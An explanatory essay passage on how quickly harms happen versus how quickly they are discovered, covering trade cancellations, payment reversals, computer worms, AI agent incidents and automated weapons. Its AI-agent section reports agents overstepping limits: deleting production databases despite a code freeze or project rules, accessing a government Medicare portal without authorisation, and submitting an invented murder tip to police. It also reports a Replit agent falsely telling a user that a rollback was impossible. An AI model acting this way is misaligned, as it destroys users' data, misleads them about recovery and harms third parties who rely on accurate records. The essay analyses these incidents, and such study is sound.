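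The time for cancelling a trade is also short. A FINRA officer should generally act within 30 minutes of learning about the trade, and before trading starts the next day even in extraordinary circumstances.

Fixed percentages produce arbitrary results for trades near the cutoff, as the Boston Beer example shows, and they let some obvious mistakes stand. Discretion could treat those cases more fairly, but a trader in a falling market has to decide within seconds whether to keep buying, and a ruling that evening comes too late to influence that choice. For errors that involve many traders at once, the case for fixed rules seems stronger. A firm that repeated Knight's mistake today would probably bear nearly all of its losses, because any trade inside the price bands would stand.

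### Quoine v B2C2: a reversal without a rule

In 2017, a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore reversed a set of automated trades without first securing the right to do so. The Singapore Court of Appeal, the country's highest court, decided the resulting case, *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), by four votes to one.

Quoine ran the exchange and placed about 98% of the market-making orders on it, using a program that copied prices from other exchanges. On 13 April 2017, its staff changed some passwords but forgot to update them in this program. The program could no longer receive outside prices and stopped placing orders for ether against bitcoin. Nobody received an error message because that setting was switched off. Over the next six days, other traders used up the remaining orders.

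By the night of 19 April, so few orders were left on the exchange that its software wrongly classed two customers as unable to repay ether they had borrowed. It began buying ether for them at the best price available. The seller was B2C2, a trading firm whose program calculated its prices from other traders' orders. With too few orders to work from, the program used a price its designer had typed in, 10 bitcoin for one ether, when the market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin.

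The two programs made 13 trades at about 250 times the market rate. B2C2 sold 309 ether, worth about 12 bitcoin, and received 3,092 bitcoin. The customers did not have most of that bitcoin in their accounts. One customer, Pulsar, had about 13.5 bitcoin, but the software sold about 3,000 on its behalf.

At 6:15 the next morning B2C2 sent Quoine an urgent e-mail with the subject "Major Quoine database breakdown". Quoine cancelled the trades that day and reversed the entries in both sides' accounts. This was easy because a customer's balance was a figure in Quoine's own database. But B2C2's program had already used nine other exchanges to sell nearly a third of the bitcoin, and Quoine could not undo those sales.

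Under Quoine's terms, an order was "irreversible" once the exchange had filled it. In a separate risk statement on its website, Quoine reserved a right to cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the judges agreed that this statement had never become part of the contract. Quoine therefore had to argue that the trades were invalid because the customers had made a mistake. One party's mistake can invalidate a contract if the other party knew about it, but two programs had made these contracts at midnight, which raised the question of whose knowledge counted.

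B2C2's software was deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output, so the majority looked at what Maxime Boonen, the director who had designed it, knew from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. This period matters because a programmer may learn of a fault later and leave the program running to profit from it. The majority then asked whether Boonen knew, or should have known, that only someone acting under a mistake would ever accept his price, and whether he meant to exploit that.

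They found that he did not. He had chosen the fallback price mainly to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 in an extraordinary market, and he learned of Quoine's fault only after the trades. The majority also held that the customers were mistaken about how the exchange would operate, not about the terms of the trades. Both sides had agreed to let programs trade for them, without a right to review the results. The majority concluded that Quoine had broken its contract.

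Jonathan Mance, dissenting, thought this approach left out the most important fact, that anyone who had seen the trades would have known at once that something had gone badly wrong. He would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have concluded. He wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords". Quoine's carelessness did not matter much to him, since a mouse could have caused the same failure by eating a cable. He would have allowed the reversal on grounds of fairness, which also let him consider whether it would harm innocent buyers of the bitcoin. B2C2 had not argued that its resales were a reason to let the trades stand.

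The majority's test makes automated contracts predictable, but few traders will satisfy it, because a programmer rarely knows in advance that every acceptance of an offer must be a mistake. Mance's test deals better with a price 250 times too high, but it would be much harder to apply to a price 20% too high, because reasonable traders could disagree and nobody would know the answer until a court ruled. A percentage threshold written into the contract would have solved both problems, as Quoine's trades exceeded every threshold in FINRA's table.

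The majority's reasoning is also hard to extend to an AI agent that works out its own prices. Boonen had typed in the number 10, so the judges could ask him why. If the agent chose the price, what its programmer knew may reveal little about the trade.

B2C2 won its case against Quoine but could not get its bitcoin back. By the time of the first trial, the price of bitcoin had risen so much that the judge refused to order Quoine to return the coins, so B2C2 had to seek damages.

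### Cards, instant payments and blockchains

Payment systems differ in who can take the money back. With a credit or debit card, the customer's bank can reverse a disputed purchase through a chargeback, which recovers the money from the shop's bank. Customers often have about 120 days to complain, although the period depends on the card network and the type of dispute. A shop that has already sent the goods can lose both the goods and the payment. Shops accept this risk because customers are more willing to pay by card if they can get their money back.

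European Union rules require an instant bank transfer to reach the recipient within ten seconds, at any hour. A thief can move the money on just as quickly, so there may be nothing left to recall by the time the victim calls the bank. Britain has dealt with this mainly through compensation. Since October 2024, banks have had to reimburse most people whom fraudsters trick into sending an instant payment within the country, up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving banks splitting the cost equally. The payment itself stays final and the thief may keep the money, but reimbursed victims get back most or all of what they lost.

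Someone who sends bitcoin or ether over a blockchain, a shared record of transactions kept by many computers, usually cannot ask a bank to reverse the payment. Once the network has confirmed a transfer, only the recipient can send the money back, unless the people who run the network agree to change the record or the software that maintains it.

They did so in 2016 for The DAO, an investment fund run by a program on the Ethereum blockchain. That June an attacker used a flaw in the program to drain about 3.6 million ether, then worth roughly $50 million. The program's waiting period stopped the attacker from spending the ether for several weeks. In July most of the network adopted new software that moved the fund's ether to a program from which investors could withdraw it. Other people's transactions were unaffected because the change moved only the fund's ether and did not return the whole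 blockchain to an earlier state. But a minority objected that a record people could rewrite after a theft was not worth having, and kept the old version running as Ethereum Classic.

The thieves who took about $1.5 billion in ether from the exchange Bybit in February 2025 faced no such delay. They soon began spreading it across many accounts and converting it to bitcoin. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea. Some people called for another change to Ethereum's record, but its developers rejected the idea. Two months later, Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, reported that less than 4% of the money had been frozen. Investigators could trace more than two thirds of it, but that did not give them the power to return it. Bybit's customers kept their balances because the exchange replaced the missing ether, partly with loans.

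In May 2025 an attacker took about $223 million from Cetus, a trading service on Sui, a smaller blockchain. The operators of Sui's computers froze about $162 million by refusing to process transactions from the attacker's accounts, then voted to return it. The attacker had already moved roughly $60 million to Ethereum, where the operators' decision had no effect. Whether the money could be recovered therefore depended largely on whether it was still on Sui.

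### Whether faster settlement leaves less time

The parties to a share trade first agree on a price and later settle, exchanging the shares for the money. The delay leaves time to find mistakes before anything changes hands. Under FINRA's rule, if false information about a company's shares causes trading at the wrong price for several days, an officer can cancel all the affected trades that have not reached their settlement date.

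When FINRA adopted that provision in 2014, US share trades settled after three business days. Since May 2024 they have settled after one. If an error began on a Monday and FINRA discovered it on Wednesday evening, an officer could have cancelled all three days' trades under three-day settlement, but could now cancel only Wednesday's. Designers of tokenised shares (shares recorded as digital tokens, often on a blockchain) hope to make settlement instant. The provision would never apply to trades that settled instantly.

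Faster settlement clearly shortens the recovery window in that case, but it does so because the rule refers to the settlement date. Quoine's exchange settled trades instantly and still reversed them the next day, because it controlled the database. The designer of a tokenised share can likewise give an administrator the power to freeze or return tokens. Companies that issue stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold a steady value against a currency such as the dollar, already freeze some stolen tokens. This power makes errors easier to correct, but token holders have to trust whoever controls it.

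Faster settlement leaves less time for a buyer or seller to go bankrupt between the trade and the exchange of money, but it also makes mistakes harder to contain, because the recipient can use the shares or money sooner. B2C2's program had begun reselling its bitcoin before anyone at Quoine knew about the trades.

### When an AI agent makes the payment

If an AI agent pays by card, the customer has the same chargeback rights as for any other card purchase. These rights mainly cover fraud and sellers who fail to deliver what they promised. Suppose a customer asks an agent for a flight to San José in Costa Rica, and the agent books one to San Jose in California. Nobody stole the card, and the airline is offering the flight that the agent bought, so the customer may have to depend on the airline's refund policy.

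US law on electronic payments from bank accounts leaves a similar gap. It limits a customer's losses from unauthorised transfers, but this generally excludes transfers made by someone to whom the customer gave the means of access. The exclusion ends once the customer tells the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. The rule was written for people who lend someone a bank card, and it is less clear how it applies to software that misinterprets an instruction.

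Payment companies have started to address the question of proof. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses digitally signed records of what a customer asked an agent to buy and what the customer approved. In the flight example, such a record could show whether the customer or the agent chose California, which would help a bank or court decide who should pay. Coinbase's x402 protocol, from the same year, lets software pay for online services in stablecoins. These payments have no built-in chargeback, so even a customer who can prove that the agent made a mistake may have to ask the seller for a refund.

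## Software faults and AI agents: spread, deletion and disclosure

An airline can refund a ticket that an AI agent booked by mistake, but the harm from software faults is often harder to reverse. A fault may spread to other machines, and each of them then needs repair even after the cause is gone. The owner can fully restore deleted data only if a copy survives. A backup doesn't help when a fault discloses data, because the owner never lost the original.

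### The Slammer worm

Shortly before 12:30 a.m. New York time on Saturday 25 January 2003, a worm (a program that copies itself between computers) began to infect machines running Microsoft's database software. In *Inside the Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) estimated that it reached more than 90% of the vulnerable machines within ten minutes. They counted just under 75,000 infected addresses, which they considered a minimum.

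At first the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds, according to *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003). Starting from one machine, that gives:

> machines infected after t seconds ≈ 2^(t ÷ 8.5)

The formula gives about 130 machines after one minute, 18,000 after two, and 75,000 after two minutes and 18 seconds. Actual growth was slower because the worm's own traffic clogged the networks it spread through, and the total rate of attempted infections levelled off after about three minutes. Still, in the early phase, a defender who waited one minute faced about 130 times as many infected machines.

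Code Red, a worm from July 2001, took 37 minutes to double the number of machines it had infected. It had to open a connection to each target and wait for a reply before sending a copy of itself. Slammer fit in a single 404-byte packet and needed no reply, so an infected machine could send out copies as fast as its internet connection allowed.

People responded quickly by ordinary standards. Within an hour, many sites were blocking Slammer's traffic, which was easy to recognise and used a channel that few other programs needed. The blocking freed the networks but did not limit the spread, because Slammer had infected nearly every machine it could long before the first filters were in place.

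Slammer carried no instructions to damage or steal data. It existed only in a computer's working memory, so restarting a machine removed it, although an unpatched machine could be infected again. The harm came from the traffic it generated, which led airlines to cancel flights and disabled cash machines and the data-entry terminals at the emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington. Moore and colleagues pointed out that this traffic also made the worm noticeable. They thought that if it had stopped spreading after ten minutes, people would probably have needed hours or days to identify the attack, and might never have found many of the infected machines.

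### The CrowdStrike update

The security company CrowdStrike sells a program that watches computers for signs of attack. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that the company released a small update at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 to collect data on possible new attack techniques. A fault in the update made the program read memory outside its proper bounds, which crashed Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the update at 05:27. According to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*, more than eight million machines crashed in those 78 minutes, an average of about 100,000 a minute.

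Withdrawing the file protected machines that had not yet received it. Machines that had already received it loaded it again at every restart, and many crashed before they could download the corrected version. CrowdStrike's *Statement on Falcon Content Update for Windows Hosts* gave instructions for repairing these machines by hand. Someone had to start each one in a restricted mode and delete the faulty file, after finding the recovery key if the disk was encrypted. If half of the eight million machines took a technician 15 minutes each, the repairs took a million hours of work.

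On 25 July CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, reported that more than 97% of its Windows sensors were back online. Reaching that point had taken six days, more than 100 times as long as the faulty file had been available. Nearly all the machines came back with their data intact, so this was close to restoration in the strict sense. But airlines had cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals had postponed appointments, and repairing the machines could not undo the harm to the people who missed them.

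### Replit: a rollback that was supposed to be impossible

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the business-software community SaaStr, was building an application with an AI agent from Replit. He had declared a code freeze and told the agent to change nothing without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). The agent still ran commands that deleted the live database. Tom's Hardware reported that the database held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

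The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback would not work and that it had destroyed every version of the database. He tried one anyway and reported, in posts reproduced by LatestLY, that "Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work." He could have learned this from Replit's documentation, which, as The Stack noted, already described a rollback that covered database changes. The rollback also discarded everything done since the saved version, although there should have been little to discard during a code freeze.

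The data was therefore recoverable, and the agent's mistaken advice could have done more lasting damage than the deletion. A user who believed it would have started re-entering the records or given up on them. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced improvements to the rollback system and automatic separation of development and live databases, according to Fortune (2025).

A few days later another agent, Google's Gemini CLI, deleted files belonging to a user named Anurag Gupta. Vanlightly writes that Gupta had only been trying out the tool, so less depended on the files.

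### PocketOS: nine seconds and a lost Saturday

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, its founder was using the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, for a routine task in a test environment. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* reports that the agent encountered mismatched login credentials and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. The deletion took nine seconds and removed both the live database and its backups, which Railway kept in the same volume.

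PocketOS's project rules prohibited the agent from running destructive commands unless a user asked for them. When Crane later asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. A model's later account of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause, but this explanation is plausible because the same command was harmless or disastrous depending on which volume it named.

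Crane noticed almost at once and contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. More than 30 hours later, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and e-mails. Some newer customers had disappeared from the database, but the payment system was still charging them.

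Crane published this account before he knew how the case would end. Abdelwahab later wrote in Railway's article *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company had recovered the database with all the customer's data. Tom's Hardware also reported the recovery. Railway kept separate copies at another site in case of hardware failure or a natural disaster. Abdelwahab explained that the deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable.

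The recovery was lucky for the customer, because Railway had not promised it. Anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but there was no delay when a program sent the same request directly to Railway's servers. Another customer had lost a volume that way eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, and in Railway's *Postgress volume lost* an employee told the customer that the deletion was immediate and permanent. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to every deletion.

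PocketOS may not have recovered exactly what it had, even with a complete copy of Friday's database. Its customers had been working from the three-month-old version in the meantime. If they had entered new bookings there, somebody then had to combine the two sets of records. Recovering the database also could not undo the disruption to the rental firms on Saturday.

### The Medicare portal

The rental firms noticed their missing bookings because they needed them. Nobody had a similar reason to notice when an OpenAI agent accessed a Services Australia data portal between about 4 and 5 a.m. on Friday 19 June 2026. Services Australia is the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent was an internal one, without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and its task was to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare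 breach* (2026) reconstructs the next three months from e-mails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament.

The agent retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later told the agency that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted data, or kept any access. When Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public in September, he also said that no personal information was believed to have been accessed "at this stage", according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

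OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. The team found it by reviewing what Information Age describes as billions of training and evaluation runs. A different incident seems to have helped prompt the search. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) begins its account of how the company learned of the breach with an incident that July at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. Without that incident, the Australian breach might have remained unknown for longer.

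OpenAI had detected the breach by 12 August but took another 29 days to contact Services Australia. It sent its message at 2:42 a.m. on 10 September to an inbox where members of the public report security problems. The agency's staff found it about 36 hours later in a daily check of the inbox, 84 days after the breach. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard of it nine days after the e-mail. OpenAI apologised and wrote that it should have handled its response better.

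Most of what the agent did cannot be reversed, but little needed to be restored. Staff could delete the test file. OpenAI could delete its copy of the data, which would contain the disclosure but not reverse it. For 84 days, though, the agency did not know that its portal had a weakness, and anyone else who found it could have used it. An e-mail in June would have come too late to stop the agent, but it would have ended that risk sooner.

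### A false tip about a murder

At about 11:30 p.m. on Saturday, 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an invented eyewitness account of a real, unsolved killing through a form on a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had set the model to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

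The tip entered police records, but the e-mail notifying the police went to spam. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that neither the police nor Anthropic knew about the tip until 28 September, 72 days later, when Anthropic found it in its own test logs. The police called the delay unacceptable and said that such cases involve real victims and grieving families.

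Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which covers this and several other kinds of case, describes their real-world impact as minimal. That seems accurate for the tip, but Anthropic can take no credit for it. If the notification had reached a detective, he or she might have spent days looking for a witness who did not exist, or questioned somebody who fitted the description. Police could have discarded the tip without harm until someone acted on it, and this remained possible for ten weeks because a spam filter caught the notification.

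A second group of Anthropic's cases took even longer to find. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems in four security tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet connection. They were in fact connected, which Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner. One of the four incidents happened in January 2026, and Anthropic did not find it until August at the earliest.

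These logs existed the whole time, so the obstacle was reading them. Anthropic eventually searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass for signs of internet access left 9.2 million that needed a closer look. At two minutes each, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 150 years to read them, and Anthropic had Claude do it. A complete record of an agent's actions lets people discover a mistake, but with this many transcripts they may need a second machine to find it in time.

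### Whether speed or late discovery did more damage

The table puts the length of each action beside the time it took somebody to discover it.

| Case | Time the action took | Delay to discovery | What people could restore | What they could not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer, 2003 | About 10 minutes to infect 90% of vulnerable machines | Less than an hour | Networks, by filtering; machines, by restarting and patching | Cancelled flights, interrupted services |
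| CrowdStrike, 2024 | 78 minutes | Less than 78 minutes | Nearly all machines, many by hand | Work and travel lost during the repairs |
| Replit, 2025 | Not reported | Soon enough for a rollback | The database | Any changes since the saved version |
| PocketOS, 2026 | 9 seconds | 10 minutes at most | The database, after more than 30 hours | A Saturday's normal business |
| Medicare portal, 2026 | About an hour | Up to 54 days for OpenAI, 84 for the agency | Little needed restoring | Confidentiality of what the agent read |
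| Philadelphia tip, 2026 | One form | 72 days | Police records, by discarding the tip | No lasting loss reported |

We can separate the two causes by imagining a change to one at a time. In the first case, each action is a hundred times slower, but people take just as long to notice it. In the second, each action runs at its real speed, but somebody notices it immediately.

The damage from the Slammer worm was mainly due to its speed. If the number of infected machines had doubled every 14 minutes, the worm would have infected about 19 in its first hour, and by then people were already installing filters. Immediate notice of the real worm would have helped very little, because nobody could have persuaded thousands of network operators to act within two minutes.

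Code Red complicates this conclusion because it spread more than a hundred times slower than Slammer, yet infected over 359,000 machines, probably more than Slammer did. Slower growth gives people a chance to intervene but does not ensure that they take it. They may not notice a slow worm as early as they noticed Slammer because it generates less traffic, and some will leave their machines unpatched even after they hear of it. Microsoft had released the patch that would have stopped Slammer months before that worm appeared.

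Either a slower release or a faster withdrawal would have reduced the harm from the CrowdStrike update. If machines crashed at a steady rate, a release a hundred times slower would have crashed about 80,000 of them in 78 minutes. At the real speed, withdrawing the file after ten minutes would have limited the number to about a million. People could undo almost all of the harm, but speed still mattered a great deal because they had to repair the machines one at a time. The idea that speed matters most for irreversible harms therefore needs an exception for harms that are easy to repair on one machine but affect eight million.

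Neither a slower deletion nor faster notice would reliably have saved PocketOS's database. A deletion lasting 15 minutes might have given Crane time to stop it, but only if he had noticed while it was under way, and he may have noticed the actual deletion because the service had already stopped working. Immediate notice of the nine-second deletion would not have helped, because no command existed to undo it. With the 48-hour delay that Railway's website already offered, noticing within ten minutes would have been more than soon enough. The lack of that delay contributed more to the loss than the agent's speed or the time anyone took to notice.

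Unlike Slammer, the Medicare and Philadelphia cases might have turned out the same if the systems had run a hundred times slower. The agent's hour in the portal would have become about four days, and OpenAI might still not have found the breach until August. Nobody was waiting on a Saturday night to stop the false tip, whether the model took one minute or a hundred to write it. Earlier discovery would have let the agency fix its portal in June and the police discard the tip in July.

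How soon people discovered each harm depended largely on whether it interrupted something they were doing. People notice a crashed computer or an empty bookings screen at once. But a file looks the same after an agent has read it, and an invented witness statement looks much like a real one, so the people affected have no reason to check until somebody tells them. They depend on the operator to search its own logs and disclose what it finds.

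In these cases, the fast failures did far more harm than the ones discovered late. The fast failures grounded aircraft and shut down emergency terminals, while those that went unnoticed for months had small effects, as far as anyone has reported. That difference was partly luck, because it depended on the spam filter and on what one particular portal contained. An agent that read patient records or submitted its false statement to a court could have gone unnoticed for just as long.

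### Why these cases give no rate

We cannot estimate from these cases how often agents do such things, because the cases are not a systematic sample. Crane and Lemkin both posted about their losses to large audiences online. Someone who loses a database and quickly restores it has little reason to write about it, and a company may have good reasons not to.

Apparent rates of unsanctioned actions by AI agents can differ widely depending on the task and which incidents are counted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs, about one in five, in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute had set the model a hacking challenge with internet access and without the safeguards used for released models. Anthropic's search of 481 million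 transcripts found four incidents of unauthorised access to outside systems, or one in about 120 million. Most of those transcripts came from quite different work, and the search counted only incidents above a certain severity. Neither rate can be used to predict how often an agent will cause trouble for an ordinary business.

The discovery times are also biased, because an incident can appear in the table only after somebody has found it. The longest delays are therefore missing, including any that have not ended yet. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three of its four security-test incidents. The other, from January, was in transcripts that the search had missed, which Anthropic came across while gathering material to share with outside evaluators.

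## Weapons and early warning: harms that cannot be undone

After most of the software failures, people could restore something, such as a database, a crashed computer or a police record, but nobody can bring back the crew when a missile hits the wrong aircraft. Governments sometimes pay bereaved families, but few people think the money makes up for a death, so the loss is irreparable in Sunstein's sense.

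People can prevent an irreversible harm only by stopping the action in time, and they lose that chance when a system acts at machine speed. Armed forces nevertheless began automating decisions to fire decades ago, because waiting can also kill people in air and missile defence.

### Why missile defence came first

A missile that skims the sea stays hidden behind the curve of the earth until it is close. If a ship's radar is *h* metres above the water and the missile is *m* metres above it, a standard approximation gives:

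> detection distance in kilometres ≈ 4.1 × (√h + √m)

A radar mounted at a height of 16 metres can first detect a missile flying at a height of 4 metres when it is about 25 kilometres away. The missile then takes about 82 seconds to arrive if it travels at 300 metres per second, and about 27 seconds at 900 metres per second.

The crew can't use all of that time. Suppose they want to hit the faster missile 5 kilometres from the ship, using an interceptor that flies equally fast. The interceptor needs almost 6 seconds to get there, and the missile would reach the ship about 6 seconds after that. This leaves the crew about 16 seconds to notice the missile, identify it and decide what to do. If an attacker fires ten missiles at once, the crew also has more targets to handle. Navies therefore installed weapons such as the US Phalanx gun, in service since 1980, which can detect, track and fire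 without waiting for a person.

Automation is also easier to justify against missiles than elsewhere in war, because the intended target has nobody on board and a shot at a false radar echo usually wastes only ammunition. This argument holds only if the system can tell a missile from an aircraft.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The US Army's Patriot system combines a radar, a control station and missile launchers. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three people.

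The first was a Royal Air Force Tornado, returning to its base in Kuwait shortly before 3 a.m. on 23 March. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), as the Tornado began its descent, the Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and displayed a symbol showing it heading straight for the battery. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and were so broad that an ordinary descent met them.

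The crew had about one minute to decide. They sent the aircraft a coded "identification friend or foe" (IFF) radio query and received no reply. They fired, as the self-defence rules allowed, and killed the pilot and navigator. FlightGlobal, citing a separate US report, gives the range as 25 kilometres.

Several things could have told the crew that the Tornado was friendly:

| Missing information | Why the crew did not have it |
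|---|---|
| An encrypted IFF reply | The Tornado's equipment had a fault, probably a power failure, that its own crew did not know about |
| An unencrypted IFF reply, if the aircraft could still send one | The battery had not loaded the codes |
| A wider picture of the airspace | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States |
| A change in the flight path | The crew fired before it happened |

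A minute is far longer than a driver needs to take over a car, but looking at the same symbol for longer would have helped the crew little. They could act but lacked the information to act well, a problem Wiener compared to ataxia. The last row of the table differs because waiting would have provided the missing information. The RAF's inquiry concluded that if the crew had held their fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But the army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and had given them little practice at recognising false alarms.

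A human in the loop approved the shot, but the approval gave little protection because it relied on the computer's classification.

Waiting would have been dangerous if the missile had been real, so a sensible crew would want to know how often such alarms are false. Suppose that for every real anti-radiation missile, 1,000 friendly aircraft fly towards the battery, and that the computer recognises every missile but mistakes one aircraft in 200 for one. Then:

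> share of alarms that are real = 1 ÷ (1 + 1,000 ÷ 200) = 1/6

In this invented example, five out of six alarms would be for friendly aircraft, even though the computer classified 99.5% of aircraft correctly. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, made a similar point in its 2005 report on the Patriot missile system. Coalition aircraft had flown 41,000 sorties during the main fighting, so even a very unlikely error could be expected to cause a shooting somewhere. The board found that the Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, which the crews did not face, and called for more operator control.

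Commanders knew about the Tornado within a day, but that did not prevent the second shooting. On 2 April, Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 returning to its aircraft carrier and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The Register (2004) quotes a reporter's account of Patriot screens that showed incoming missiles where there was either nothing or a friendly aircraft. On one occasion, an employee of the manufacturer ran into a command post shouting "Don't shoot!"

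According to *Army of None*, a 2018 book by the defence analyst Paul Scharre, the officer in charge on 2 April had only ordered the launchers to be made ready. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as they were ready. A separate approval step might have saved White, but it would not have saved the Tornado's crew, because the people at that battery approved the shot.

Better information might have helped in both cases, and some of the British remedies were meant to provide it. The head of RAF Strike Command recommended two measures that do not require anyone to think faster during the final minute: every aircraft should exchange an IFF signal with a control authority after take-off, and the Tornado's cockpit should warn its crew of every kind of IFF failure.

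### The "flash war" argument

In the Patriot shootings, machines misidentified aircraft on their own side. Scharre is concerned about what happens when two opposing forces both automate. He is a former US Army Ranger who, as TIME reports, led the working group that drafted the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. He compares the risk to the 2010 flash crash, and warned in Foreign Policy (2018) that battlefields have nothing like the circuit breakers that pause trading in a stock. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he described a possible "flash war", in which machines react to each other so quickly that people struggle to control the escalation.

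The argument needs four premises:

1. Rival forces let machines respond to an attack without approval, because each expects to lose if it waits.
2. Neither can predict how the two systems will behave together, because each keeps its software secret.
3. Each response tends to provoke a stronger one.
4. The exchange runs faster than leaders can learn of it and stop it.

A simple model separates the third premise from the fourth. If each response is *r* times as strong as the act that provoked it, then:

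> strength of the nth response = r^n × strength of the first act

With *r* at 1.5, the tenth response is about 58 times as strong as the first act. With *r* at 0.8, it is about a tenth as strong, and the exchange dies out. The result is the same whether each response takes a second or a day, so speed alone doesn't cause escalation. But speed does limit how long leaders have to telephone each other and lower *r*. They have ten seconds if each response takes a second, and more than a week if each takes a day. Kennedy and Khrushchev took nearly two weeks to resolve the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

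The flash crash supports the second premise well, because much of the damage came from programs that were each working normally. Two air defence systems that each pass every test could likewise behave badly when they interact.

War is harder to stop than trading. In 2010, exchanges could pause trading for everyone and cancel the worst trades afterwards, but nobody has that authority over two armies, and nobody can undo an air strike. An essay from the University of Pennsylvania's Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law argues that, without a way to halt all sides, a human in the loop may only delay escalation, and could even make it worse by adding uncertainty. A country that halts alone may simply be attacked again. War also has no obvious equivalent of the buyers who eventually step in when prices fall, because casualties tend to increase the pressure to retaliate.

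Other differences make a flash war less likely than a flash crash. An order to sell costs almost nothing and arrives in milliseconds, while aircraft and ships take minutes or hours to arrive and launchers run out of missiles. Armed forces can also choose what to automate. A system that only shoots down incoming missiles has little ability to escalate a conflict, unless it mistakes a rival's aircraft for a missile, as the Patriot system did with an allied aircraft.

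The argument is therefore most convincing for cyberattacks and for drones or ships already within range of each other, and weaker for a war between countries whose forces have yet to move. Nobody has observed a flash war, so we can't estimate its likelihood from past cases. Even a small risk deserves attention, though, because the losses would be permanent and, according to Scharre, whom Rodriguez quotes, nobody has a good answer for how to end a war fought at superhuman speed.

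### Nuclear warning and the minutes available

Nuclear missiles are slow by comparison. Sandberg puts their flight time between Moscow and Washington at about 30 minutes, roughly enough for the two leaders to negotiate by telephone. Between Islamabad and Delhi, it is about five minutes.

Suppose that detecting a launch, checking the warning and reaching the leader take eight minutes, and carrying out an order takes two. An American or Russian leader then has 20 minutes to think. An Indian or Pakistani leader has none, because the missile lands before the warning reaches anyone who can act on it. India and Pakistan are so close together that this happens even if no computer acts quickly.

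The deadline also depends on policy. A leader who wants to launch weapons that the attack would destroy must do so before the missiles land. If the country can still retaliate afterwards, for example from submarines, its leader can wait to see whether the warning was true. Waiting matters because nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launching it, so a mistaken response to a false alarm cannot be undone.

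On 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system falsely reported the launch of five American missiles. Rodriguez writes that protocol required Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty, to report an attack to his superiors. Petrov reported a malfunction instead. He later explained that he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles and that he did not fully trust the new system. Ground radar had not confirmed the launch. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight reflected off high clouds as the flames of rocket engines.

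Petrov and the Patriot crew both received false warnings that their systems reported with high confidence. Petrov had minutes to respond, while the crew had about one minute. He also used his time differently, checking the warning against information the satellites could not provide. He could wait because ground radar would have detected real missiles before they landed, whereas the Patriot crew believed that the missile was coming for them.

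Other people stood between Petrov and a launch order, so nobody can say that a different report from him would have started a war. The extra time made good judgment possible, but another officer with the same minutes might have passed the warning on.

### What "human control" would require

Hardly any government says that machines should decide alone whom to kill. The disagreement is over what people have to do, and when.

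The Pentagon's directive, revised in 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each attack, so a commander can exercise judgment earlier, by deciding where and for how long to switch a weapon on. Most new autonomous weapons need an additional review by senior officials, but the directive exempts some supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against very fast or very numerous attacks. The exempt systems include the defences that navies automated first.

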